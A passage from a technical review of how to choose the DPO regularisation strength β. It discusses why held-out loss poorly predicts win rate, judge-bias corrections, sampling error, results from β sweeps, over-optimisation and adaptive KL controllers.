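Reward accuracy on stored pairs, the share of pairs in a dataset for which the model's implicit reward is higher for the chosen answer, also fails this requirement. It weights answers by how often they appear in the data, and the model may hardly ever give them. It still makes sense as a measure of prediction. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which analyses DPO as a predictor of preferences, studies a version that gives half credit for ties.

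For example, suppose the reference model gives an excellent answer 45% of the time, a plain answer 45% of the time and a poor answer 10% of the time. The dataset contains only pairs of excellent and plain answers, with the excellent one chosen. Training changes the probabilities to 9% for the excellent answer, 1% for the plain one and 90% for the poor one. The excellent answer's probability has fallen by a smaller factor than the plain answer's, so reward accuracy is 100%, and at β = 0.1 the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.59. But the win rate against an opponent that always gives the plain answer has fallen from 59% to 10%.

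### Why a lower DPO loss can mean a lower win rate

Zhang and Ranganath distinguish two properties a training objective might have. The first is that the best model under the objective also has the best win rate. DPO has this property in a qualified form, because its ideal solution is only the best model within some distance of the reference model. The second, which DPO lacks, is that every improvement in the objective improves the win rate.

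Training on stored data only partly explains why DPO's loss doesn't measure win rate. An idealised DPO would constantly draw fresh answers from the model in training and from the opponent, and would know the exact preference probabilities. Its loss would still measure how well the model's log-ratios predict preferences, not how often the model's answers win.

In one of their examples, raters prefer answer a to b 90% of the time and b to c 60% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that they prefer a to c. The starting model, which is also the opponent, produces a, b and c with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The table compares two possible trained models at β = 1.

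| | Probabilities of a, b, c | DPO loss | Win rate | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.60, 0.07, 0.33 | 0.59 | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Model 2 | 0.56, 0.43, 0.01 | 0.64 | 70.8% | 0.86 |

Model 1 has the lower loss, but it also has a lower win rate and has diverged further from the starting model. These differences in win rate and divergence are small, but they prove that a lower loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate or less divergence. Both models have the same β and there is no sampling noise, so this problem is separate from the mismatch between losses at different β. It may help explain why loss was such an unreliable guide within a single β in the sweep by Mahadik and colleagues.

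Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate. In their experiments, they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on two datasets that they had relabelled with a judge model, and used the same judge to score the results, so they knew the preferences exactly. DPO with stronger regularisation reached about the win rate that its ideal solution predicts, but DPO with weaker regularisation and RLHF both fell short. Among variants trained directly on some form of win rate, no choice of h or β was best throughout. They attribute these results to the difficulty of the optimisation, since runs that reached a better training loss also tended to have better win rates.

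### The result depends on the opponent

The proof assumes a fixed opponent. Changing the opponent can reverse which of two models has the higher win rate, even if preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. In the earlier example, the odds are 4 to 1 that an excellent answer beats a plain one and 49 to 1 that a plain answer beats a poor one. Under Bradley–Terry these odds multiply, so the odds are 196 to 1 that an excellent answer beats a poor one. This gives the following win rates.

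| Opponent always gives | Steady model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| the excellent answer | 20% | 35% |
| the plain answer | 50% | 57% |
| the poor answer | 98% | 85% |

Excellent and plain answers both nearly always beat the poor answer, so the uneven model gains almost nothing by giving excellent answers instead of plain ones. Its poor answers only tie with the poor answer.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) ranked 20 models on the AlpacaEval prompts 20 times, using each model in turn as the opponent. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. Near-ties probably account for some of the movement, since a tiny change in win rate can swap two neighbouring models.

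Some opponents are also more informative than others. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 opponents on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. They compared the ranking each opponent produced with one based on all pairings, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, τ was 0.96 when the opponent was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, but 0.82 when it was o3, the strongest. Because o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, a simple count of wins on those prompts could not separate the others. Very weak opponents caused the same problem by losing to every other model on many prompts.

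A sweep over β should therefore use an opponent that its runs beat about half the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise comparing three or fewer models directly with each other, without a common opponent.

### Cyclic preferences and disagreement between people

A group's preferences can also form a cycle, even when each person's are consistent, and then no single ranking is right. Suppose three people compare models A, B and C, which might be three runs of a sweep. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so each of those win rates is 67%.

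Ranked by win rate, C comes first against A, A comes first against B, and B comes first against C. A Bradley–Terry or Elo fit to all the results gives the three models equal scores and predicts 50% for every pairing, which is wrong for all of them. Each win rate correctly describes one pairing but is not a general measure of quality.

Judge models produce such cycles on individual prompts. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Xu and colleagues found cycles on about 4% of prompts when the three models differed clearly in ability and about 8% when all three were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles appeared on more than 20% of prompts. The team found no cycles among their 20 models after averaging over all prompts and both orders of presentation, but they did find milder inconsistencies. For example, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which had a 68% win rate against Claude 3 Opus. Bradley–Terry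 therefore predicts a 68% win rate for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the actual rate was 72%.

Outright cycles are therefore unlikely to upset a comparison of very different models. The risk is greater with neighbouring values of β, because they tend to produce models of similar quality. Comparing every run with every other, and fitting one set of scores to the results, removes the dependence on a single opponent. When Xu and colleagues did this, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's length-controlled ranking and human votes on Chatbot Arena rose only from 95.0% to 96.4%.

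Averaging over people hides disagreement even when their preferences form no cycle. A win rate of 60% could mean that each person prefers the new model on 60% of prompts, or that 60% of people always prefer it and 40% never do. A developer might release the model in the first case but hesitate in the second.

The proof also does not imply that the recorded preferences are correct. Zhang and Ranganath define the preference probabilities by the environment where the preferences are collected. If raters in that environment favour confident errors over honest uncertainty, a model that makes confident errors will have a higher win rate than one that admits uncertainty, and the win rate will still satisfy both conditions. Their conclusion concerns what preference data alone can support, so it gives no reason to ignore other evidence, such as tests with known answers. Even the length-controlled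 win rate on AlpacaEval 2 relies on an assumption from outside the preference data, that a preference for length should not count.

### Sampling error

A benchmark estimates a win rate from a limited number of prompts. If the true rate is t and the prompts are independent, the standard error over n prompts is √(t(1 − t)/n). For AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and a rate near 50%, this is √(0.25/805), or 1.76 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, which is about ±3.5 points. At the same rate, the interval is about ±3.6 points for the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0 and about ±11 for a test of 80 prompts. An interval of ±1 point would take about 9,600 prompts.

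The interval for a single run's win rate accounts for the choice of prompts but not for the random training seed, which can shift the result further. If two runs were scored against the same opponent and their results were independent, the difference between their win rates would have an interval of about ±4.9 points. Using the same prompts for both runs usually narrows this interval, because a prompt that is easy for one run tends to be easy for the other, and this shared variation cancels when the win rates are subtracted.

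Benchmarks are small for comparing two models through a shared opponent. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many prompts such a comparison needs if it counts only those on which the two models get different verdicts against the opponent. If one model does better on 55% of these prompts, a developer needs 617 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the lead with a one-sided test at the 5% level. With the most informative opponent they tested, 61% of prompts separated an average pair of models, so the benchmark would need about 1,010 prompts. With o3 as the opponent, it would need about 1,370. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard v2.0 each have fewer than 1,010 prompts.

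Selecting the best-scoring run from a sweep over β adds an upward bias to its measured win rate. If nine values of β gave equally good models and their sampling errors were independent, the best-scoring run on 805 prompts would on average appear about 2.6 points better than it was. The bias is smaller, but still present, when the runs share prompts. A developer can avoid it by scoring the selected run again on prompts not used to select it.

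### Correcting for a fallible judge

More prompts don't help if the judge model makes systematic mistakes. Call its sensitivity the chance that it picks the evaluated model's answer when people would, and its specificity the chance that it picks the opponent's answer when people would. The judge reports a win in two situations, when it correctly recognises one and when it mistakes a loss for one, so

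observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7, an observed win rate of 55% corresponds to a true rate of (0.55 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.25/0.5, or 50%. The apparent five-point lead comes entirely from the judge's errors. These errors also halve every difference between runs, so a true gap of ten points appears as five.

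The formula comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models, estimating sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set labelled by people and widening the confidence interval to allow for errors in those estimates. They tested the method on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a random tenth of the votes for calibration. The correction reduced the bias in the win rates of all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time, but they were about ±9 to ±13 points.

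These intervals are so wide because of the division by sensitivity + specificity − 1. In the worked example that quantity is 0.5, so the interval on 805 prompts would double from ±3.5 to about ±7 points even if the two error rates were known exactly. If the developer estimated the error rates from 200 human labels, half of them wins and half losses, the interval would be about ±14 points. That width accurately reflects the uncertainty, but it is too large to separate most neighbouring values of β.

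If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every run, the correction cannot change the order of the runs, and a developer who only wants the best β does not need it. Sensitivity and specificity may well differ between runs, though, because β can change an answer's style as well as its quality. Suppose a second run also has a true win rate of 50%, but its style raises the judge's sensitivity to 0.85 and lowers its specificity to 0.65. The judge then reports 60% for this run and 55% for the first one, although people like them equally.

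*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when researchers calibrate a judge on one model and reuse that calibration for another. In its case study, two judges marked exam answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as right or wrong. In mathematics, each judge was about equally reliable for both models. In biology, reliability, measured as sensitivity + specificity − 1, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen with one judge, and 0.18 and 0.53 with the other. Sharing calibration between the models in biology favoured the wrong one with high confidence. Fiedler notes that the same bias formula covers win rates, and recommends reporting the judge's reliability for each model before trusting a corrected comparison, which requires some human labels for every model.

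*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach, building the judge's error rates into the estimate and letting them vary between kinds of answer.

### How much human labelling a judge can save

Even if every run needs its own human labels, a judge may reduce how many are needed. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, derive a limit on this reduction. Let ρ be the correlation, across prompts, between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. However many verdicts the judge provides, an unbiased estimate that combines them with the human labels can be at most 1/(1 − ρ²) times as efficient as one from the human labels alone.

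For the judge in the worked example, at a true win rate of 50%, ρ² is about 0.25 and the limit is 1.34, so 100 human labels used with this judge are worth at most 134 without it.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that the limit is at most 2 when the judge's rate of agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own score. This condition is meant to cover new models that outperform their judges. A model with a win rate near 50% may not meet it, because a judge can easily agree with people more than half the time. At that win rate, though, a judge that is equally reliable on wins and losses must agree with people on over 85% of prompts to save more than half the labels. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the limit was below 2 for all six models, though close to it for some.

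High agreement does not rule out a large bias. A judge that agrees with people on 85% of prompts can still overstate one model's win rate by 15 points and understate another's by 15, if all its mistakes favour the first model and count against the second. Its ranking of two models is therefore guaranteed to be correct only if their true win rates differ by more than 30 points.

The simple correction formula can give a higher-variance estimate than the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues compared it with taking the win rate directly from the same number of human labels. On Chatbot Arena, the direct estimate had the lower variance for all seven judges they tried, although on AlpacaEval the corrected estimate from GPT-4.1-mini did better. The formula uses human labels only to measure the judge's errors, not to estimate the win rate directly. Dorner and colleagues analyse an estimator that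 uses the labels for both purposes and, with the best weighting, never has a higher variance than the human labels alone. For a sweep, that favours using the judge to narrow the candidates and the human labels to compare the two or three leading values of β directly.

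## What sweeps of fixed β have found

Since theory gives no starting value for β, most evidence about which values work comes from sweeps. Mahadik and colleagues ran the most detailed one, which used about 11,849 H100 GPU-hours, 8,454 for training and 3,395 for evaluation. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a preference dataset from the Olmo 3 project. They tried between 10 and 18 combinations of learning rate and β at each size, including nine that were common to all five sizes. They also ran those nine combinations on Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and again on the five Qwen3 models with UltraFeedback in place of Dolci.

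Every model was tested on eleven benchmarks. Four used a judge model to measure chat quality: AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and an Elo score. The other seven were static and covered school mathematics (GSM8K), school science (ARC-Challenge), graduate-level science (GPQA), everyday common sense (HellaSwag), physical common sense (PIQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and instructions whose completion a program can check (IFEval).

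The best and worst settings for the 4B model differed by 295 Elo points, more than the gain from DPO itself. Because the settings differ in learning rate as well as β, this gap is only an upper limit on what β contributed within that grid.

### How regret measures a bad choice

The benchmarks use different scales, so Mahadik and colleagues converted each score into standard deviations above or below the average setting for that model size. They then averaged these over the chat benchmarks, the static benchmarks, or all eleven. Regret measures how far a chosen setting falls short of the best one, as a fraction of the distance from best to worst:

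regret = (best − chosen) / (best − worst).

Suppose the best setting averages 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, the worst averages 1.8 below it, and a developer picks one that averages 0.3 above it. The regret is (1.2 − 0.3) / (1.2 + 1.8) = 0.3. The best setting always has a regret of 0 and the worst a regret of 1.

Regret depends on which settings the grid contains. A regret of 1 is a serious loss if the settings differ as much as they did in Elo at 4 billion parameters, but trivial if they all score about the same.

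### Choosing by held-out loss

Picking the setting with the lowest loss on 1,300 held-out pairs gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks. It did only a little better on the static benchmarks (0.50) and on all eleven benchmarks together (0.53). Picking at random would give about 0.5 if settings were spread evenly between best and worst. At 0.6 billion parameters, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst for chat.

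Mahadik and colleagues also compared whole rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Across all five sizes, the correlation between low loss and good benchmark results was 0.10 for static benchmarks, 0.18 for chat and 0.14 overall.

Ranking learning rates only against others at the same β did not make the loss a reliable predictor of overall benchmark results. The correlation between the two ranged from −0.67 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.67 at 14 billion. The individual correlations are rough because each β had only a few learning rates.

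Reward accuracy is comparable across β, because multiplying a margin by a positive β does not change which answer has the higher implicit reward. Within each β, reward accuracy on the training pairs ranked learning rates almost perfectly for the two smallest models, with correlations of 0.95 and 1.00. For the three larger models, the correlations were −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11.

Kruzhilov tried a third approach, computing every run's held-out loss with β set to 1, which puts all the losses on one scale. But in the HelpSteer3 sweep, this loss was lowest roughly where the model had moved furthest from the reference model. Choosing the run with the lowest loss would therefore favour models that had moved further, whether or not their answers had improved.

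Choosing the run with the lowest held-out loss gave lower regret in an automated search that Mahadik and colleagues ran before building their grids. The search tried to minimise that loss, with 20 runs per model size and values of β up to 1. The lowest-loss runs had β between 0.011 and 0.064, and their average regret was 0.16 on static benchmarks and 0.39 on chat. Some of the improvement may come from the wider range of settings, since a few very bad runs widen the gap between best and worst and so shrink the regret of a middling run. Even in this search, the lowest-loss run at 1.7 billion parameters came 16th out of 18 for chat.

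### Which benchmarks agree with each other

A developer who stops using the loss to compare settings has to decide which benchmark to use instead. For each group of benchmarks, the table shows the average correlation between pairs of benchmarks across the settings, and which setting came first. Learning rates are in millionths.

| Qwen3 size | Agreement, chat | Agreement, static | Best for chat (learning rate, β) | Best for static (learning rate, β) |
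|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 8, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 |
| 1.7B | 0.84 | 0.27 | 4, 0.02 | 8, 0.01 |
| 4B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.4, 0.01 | 2, 0.01 |
| 8B | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.4, 0.01 | 4, 0.01 |
| 14B | 0.63 | −0.10 | 0.4, 0.01 | 4, 0.02 |

Rankings of the settings were positively correlated for every pair of chat benchmarks at every model size, but the average correlation between static benchmarks was close to zero. Noise probably doesn't fully explain the static results, because unrelated rankings of 15 settings would give correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.27, and the standard deviation among static pairs was 0.64 at 8 billion parameters. Some pairs of static benchmarks therefore gave similar rankings, while others gave opposing ones. Mathematics, common sense and truthfulness are different abilities, and a setting that improves one can harm another.

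For the three larger models, the best learning rate for static benchmarks was five to ten times the best one for chat. The best β varied much less. It was 0.01 in seven of the ten cases and never more than 0.04.

Averaging over several chat benchmarks made the choice of setting more stable. Mahadik and colleagues repeatedly resampled the benchmarks in each group and checked whether the same one of the nine common settings still came first. It did in 52% to 94% of resamples for the chat benchmarks, depending on model size, and in 48% to 71% for all eleven benchmarks.

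The chat results also depended little on the judge model, provided the trained model was not too small. For trained models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, the Qwen and Gemma judges' rankings of the nine settings by overall chat quality had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. At 0.6 billion the correlation was −0.27, possibly because the answers from different settings were too similar to tell apart. Rankings on single benchmarks depended more on the judge. On MT-Bench, for example, the correlation was only 0.45 at 14 billion parameters. Two judges can also share a bias, so even a high correlation does not show that people would rank the settings the same way.

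The chat benchmarks generally agreed with each other, except on Llama 3.1 8B. For that model, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and Elo agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.92, but AlpacaEval 2 correlated negatively with all three. AlpacaEval 2 was the only one of the four on which the judge gave a single-token verdict with no written reasoning. Mahadik and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause but did not test it. The setting with the best chat average was the same with or without AlpacaEval 2, but a developer using AlpacaEval 2 alone, as many DPO papers do, would have ranked the settings very differently.

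### Moving a setting to another model or dataset

In the Qwen3 sweep, tuning a small model and reusing its setting on a large one to save compute often failed. The chat-quality rankings of the nine common settings were positively correlated between the 0.6B and 1.7B models (0.70) and among the 4B, 8B and 14B models (0.48 to 0.82). Every correlation between models from different groups was negative, from −0.72 to −0.13.

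The learning rate seems to explain more of this than β. Across all eleven benchmarks combined, the best β was 0.01 at every size, while the best learning rate generally fell as models grew beyond 1.7 billion parameters. Using the 1.7B model's best setting for the 4B model gave a regret of 0.997, even though that setting had the same β as the 4B model's own best and only twice its learning rate. The same setting gave a regret of just 0.29 for the 8B model, which is further from the 1.7B model in size. Model size alone does not obviously explain that pattern, and chance may have contributed, since each setting was trained with only one seed.

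Changing the preference data had a larger effect on the best β. The table shows the best of the nine common settings on each dataset, again over all eleven benchmarks, and the regret from using that setting on the other dataset.

| Qwen3 size | Best on Dolci (learning rate, β) | Best on UltraFeedback (learning rate, β) | Regret, Dolci setting on UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback setting on Dolci |
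|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4, 0.01 | 4, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best of the nine settings for each dataset was the worst for the other. Both datasets were tested with the same starting model and benchmarks, so the difference comes from the preference data and the length of training. UltraFeedback has about a quarter as many pairs as the other dataset, so each run made 469 updates instead of 2,031, and a shorter run may need larger steps.

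In the 1.7B row, the two best settings have the same learning rate, so only β differs. A fourfold error in β gave a regret of 0.25 in one direction and 0.11 in the other. Regrets were much higher at larger model sizes, where the learning rate was also wrong.

The UltraFeedback results also weaken the case for 0.01 as a new default. For models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, the best β was 0.04, the highest value in the grid, so the best value for that dataset could be the customary 0.1 or higher. Of the two UltraFeedback runs that Kruzhilov matched for loss, the one with β = 0.02 had a much higher win rate than the one with 0.01, although their learning rates also differed.

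Settings did not transfer reliably between model families either. The rankings of settings had a correlation of 0.67 between Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B, −0.67 between Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, and −0.40 between Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The best β on all benchmarks was 0.01 for the two smaller Llama models and 0.02 for the largest. These three pairs show that rankings can reverse between families, but they are too few to estimate how often that happens.

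### Stopping weak runs early

Short runs of the target model predicted its final ranking of settings better than full runs of a different model did. After 600 steps, about 30% of training, the rankings on all eleven benchmarks correlated with the final rankings at 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63 for the Qwen3 models, from smallest to largest. For the 4B model, the setting that led at step 600 was also the best at the end.

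Mahadik and colleagues found that, on Llama, the run that led after 20% of training also finished first for the 3B and 8B models, but choosing it for the 1B model gave a regret of 0.145. No single stopping point was reliable in every case. For Qwen3 1.7B on UltraFeedback, the correlation between the early and final chat rankings was only 0.08 at step 96, about a fifth of the way through training, and 0.72 at step 144.

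For the 4B model, training all 18 settings to 30% and then finishing the best three would take about 745 GPU-hours instead of 1,787. The early scores came from checkpoints of full-length runs, in which the learning rate was still decaying to zero. It is therefore safer to start full-length runs and stop the weak ones than to use short runs with a compressed schedule, which may behave differently.

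### Automated search

A grid search fixes its settings in advance, while adaptive search methods use the results so far to decide which settings to try next. Mahadik and colleagues compared four adaptive methods with random search, which ignores earlier results.

The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) models where good and poor settings have occurred and proposes new ones where good results are relatively common. Conformalised quantile regression (CQR) predicts a range of likely scores for each untried setting and uses those ranges to choose the next one. Asynchronous successive halving (ASHA) starts many runs, compares them at a few checkpoints and stops roughly the weaker half each time. Bayesian optimisation with Hyperband (BOHB) combines this kind of early stopping with a model that proposes new settings.

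The comparison was simulated because training hundreds of new models would have cost too much. The team used their existing Qwen3 runs to estimate the scores of settings in between, and did this in four ways. One used a Gaussian process, which fits a smooth surface through the known results, and the other three used the nearest one, three or five known settings. Every method searched for the best chat quality, with 25 random seeds.

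The table gives the average score of the setting that random search recommended, in standard deviations above the average setting, and each other method's gain over random search. An asterisk marks gains whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Estimate based on | Random search | TPE | CQR | ASHA | BOHB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 1.07 | +0.05* | +0.08* | +0.08* | +0.10* |
| Nearest setting | 1.22 | +0.04 | +0.09* | +0.01 | +0.03 |
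| Nearest three | 1.07 | +0.06* | +0.11* | +0.04* | +0.05* |
| Nearest five | 0.95 | +0.09* | +0.16* | +0.02 | +0.06* |

CQR was the only method with a clear gain over random search in all four versions. The gains were small compared with what random search achieved alone, and they varied with model size. Under the Gaussian process, CQR's largest gain was 0.20, at 8 billion parameters. At 14 billion, ASHA gained 0.29 and BOHB gained 0.24. At 1.7 billion, no method clearly beat random search.

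These gains also required a lot of compute. Each search ran two training runs at a time for eight times as long as one full run takes, so it used about as much compute as 16 full runs. For a model with 4 billion parameters, that is roughly 1,600 GPU-hours, nearly as much as the whole grid of 18 settings. With an eighth of that compute, no method differed detectably from random search, because the search generally ended before a method could use the results of its early runs.

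The budgets counted training but not evaluation, which made up about 29% of the compute in the real sweep. Leaving out evaluation favours ASHA and BOHB in particular, because they need benchmark scores at intermediate checkpoints as well as at the end. The 25 seeds varied the search but not the training, so the intervals in the table don't account for the chance that a setting's recorded score was lucky.

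### Over-optimisation at small β

If β = 0.01 was both the best value on Dolci and the lowest in the grid, a lower value might do better, but earlier experiments show that the improvement has to end somewhere. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this limit in RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, optimised against it, and found that pushing its score too high could lower the gold score.

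DPO shows the same rise and fall, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tested seven values of β, with one pass through 92,000 preference pairs and a fixed learning rate. They then used GPT-4 Turbo to compare each model's summaries of 256 posts with the summaries in the dataset.

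Smaller values of β produced models with a larger KL divergence from the reference model. As the divergence increased, the win rate rose to a peak and then fell. With 256 prompts, each win rate near 50% is uncertain by about ±6 points, so the rise and fall is better established than the position of the peak.

To describe the curve, the team borrowed a formula from the work on RLHF:

score = d × (a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence.

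The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. When both are positive, the score rises until log d = a/b − 1 and then falls. The formula fitted the DPO win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d did about as well. The evidence therefore supports a rise followed by a fall, but doesn't favour this formula over the quadratic in d.

Over-optimisation began early in most of the runs with small β. Their win rates peaked after a quarter of the data, then fell as the models kept diverging from their reference models. The smallest model diverged furthest and its win rate fell almost at once, while the 6.9B model was more resistant to over-optimisation. As in the later Qwen3 sweep, neither the loss nor reward accuracy was a useful guide to a DPO model's win rate.

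Length explains part of the damage, since DPO models often learn to write longer answers when the preferred answers in the data are longer. But adding a length penalty did not remove the hump and may have made it worse.

Rafailov and colleagues offer a more general explanation: preference data doesn't determine a single best model. If a dataset has one prompt and two contradictory labels, one preferring answer A to answer B and the other B to A, and the reference model gives A and B equal probability, then the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained model also gives them equal probability. The loss is therefore the same for a sensible model that gives A and B half the probability each and for one that gives each the same tiny probability and puts the rest on answer C, which appears nowhere in the data. Real datasets cover only a minute share of possible answers, so they leave the probabilities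 of far more answers undetermined.

The hump is compatible with a best β of 0.01 on Dolci, because the location of the peak can vary with the model, data and learning rate. It may also explain why doubling the learning rate at β = 0.01 took Qwen3 4B from the best setting to nearly the worst. A β this low restrains the model only weakly, so larger steps could have carried it past the peak.

### Other recent sweeps

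The clearest support for very small values of β comes from online DPO, in which the model keeps writing new pairs of answers during training and a judge model labels them. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used this method to train Qwen3 models to write stories, and scored the results with a larger judge they had trained on Reddit votes. They tested β values of 0.1, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002. The smallest had the highest peak Elo score, 1,122 compared with 357 for β = 0.1. Peak Elo rose as β fell, except that 0.02 scored slightly higher than 0.01. As in the Dolci sweep, the best value was at the edge of the range tested.

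Online training may tolerate a smaller β because the judge keeps labelling the model's new answers. If the model drifts towards a new kind of answer, the next batch of pairs includes it, and the judge can mark it down. Ordinary DPO has no such correction. The Elo scores need some caution because a learned judge can reward formulaic writing. In one of the team's main runs, at a default β of 0.02, 94% of the stories from the highest-scoring checkpoint began with the same line.

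Other sweeps found the best β inside the range tested, rather than at either end. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested three values of β in another online method, and the middle one, 0.03, gave the best final results on two static benchmarks and AlpacaEval. The researchers also changed the weight of the method's bonus for exploring new answers along with β, so the result does not isolate the effect of β.

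Dong (2025), in *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training*, tested five values of β on a 0.5-billion-parameter model. The Arena-Hard win rate was 18.6% at β = 0.001, 22.5% at 0.01, 21.8% at 0.02, 19.7% at 0.05 and 17.9% at 0.1, and MT-Bench gave the same order for the top three. With 500 prompts, the results at 0.01 and 0.02 are too close to separate, but performance appears to fall on either side of them. Dong used a variant of the DPO loss that counts only the 40% of tokens scored as most important and uses a much larger model as the reference, so its β is not on the same scale as in ordinary DPO.

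On some tasks, β barely affects accuracy. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* tested β on the task of deciding whether two questions had the same meaning, with the correct label as the chosen answer. Values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 gave accuracies within 0.1 percentage points of each other. The model had already learned the task in supervised fine-tuning, and with only two possible answers it had little room to drift towards bad answers.

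In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) tested β in finer steps, training three 7B models at 13 values from 0.0005 to 0.1. Qwen1.5 changed smoothly as β varied, Llama 2 failed the logic questions at every β, and Mistral passed them on average only at 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. Pollanen describes this range as a narrow band in which the model's abilities reorganise.

The evidence for the band is thin. There were only three logic questions, and each run had 200 steps with four pairs per step. Between β = 0.008 and 0.020, Mistral's average logic score ranged from −0.06 to +0.16, where a positive score means that the model favoured the right answers. When Pollanen repeated the run at β = 0.006 with five seeds, the standard deviation of that score was about 0.13, so much of the apparent band could be seed noise. The repeated runs are more useful as a warning about other sweeps that train each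 setting only once, including the one by Mahadik and colleagues. The variance across seeds on the logic questions was 27 times as high for Mistral as for Llama 2.

Pollanen also tested whether the order of β values matters. One group of Mistral runs trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01, and another trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. Over five seeds, the average logic score was +0.29 for the first group and −0.12 for the second. Pollanen concludes that training at a higher β does damage that lowering β later does not repair. But the second group also trained for twice as long, and longer training can harm a DPO model even at a constant β. A control group trained for 400 steps at 0.01 would separate the two explanations, and the answer matters for any method that changes β during training.

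## Trials of β adjusted batch by batch

A sweep keeps β constant within each run, and Mahadik and colleagues found that the best value changed with the preference data. Some researchers instead adjust β during training, using measurements from the run. If this adjustment worked without supervision, a single run could replace a sweep.

### A controller from reinforcement learning

The idea is older than DPO. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used RLHF to train GPT-2 models to continue passages from books in a given style and to summarise articles. They noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. In some experiments, they therefore chose a target for the divergence and let β vary. At each update they computed the relative error

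e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2,

and then set

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e).

One of their experiments had a target of 8. If the measured divergence is 8.8, the error e is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. If the divergence is 12, e would be 0.5 but is capped at 0.2, so β rises by 2%, the maximum per update. At that rate β doubles in 35 updates, which is quick for a run of about 2,000 batches.

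The controller steers a run towards a divergence that somebody still has to choose. Ziegler and colleagues found that a larger divergence gave a higher reward but less natural text. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control and still searched over starting coefficients from 0.2 to 0.4. The researchers also discarded every run that ended with a divergence above 20, because in their experience such runs tended to exploit the reward with repetitive text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the reward in a run with adaptive control fell from about halfway through. The paper attributes this to the model having moved so far that the KL penalty came to dominate the reward.

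Such a controller suits DPO less well than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning generates new answers throughout training, so estimating the KL divergence takes almost no extra computation. DPO trains on stored answers, so measuring the divergence properly requires an extra step of sampling from the model.

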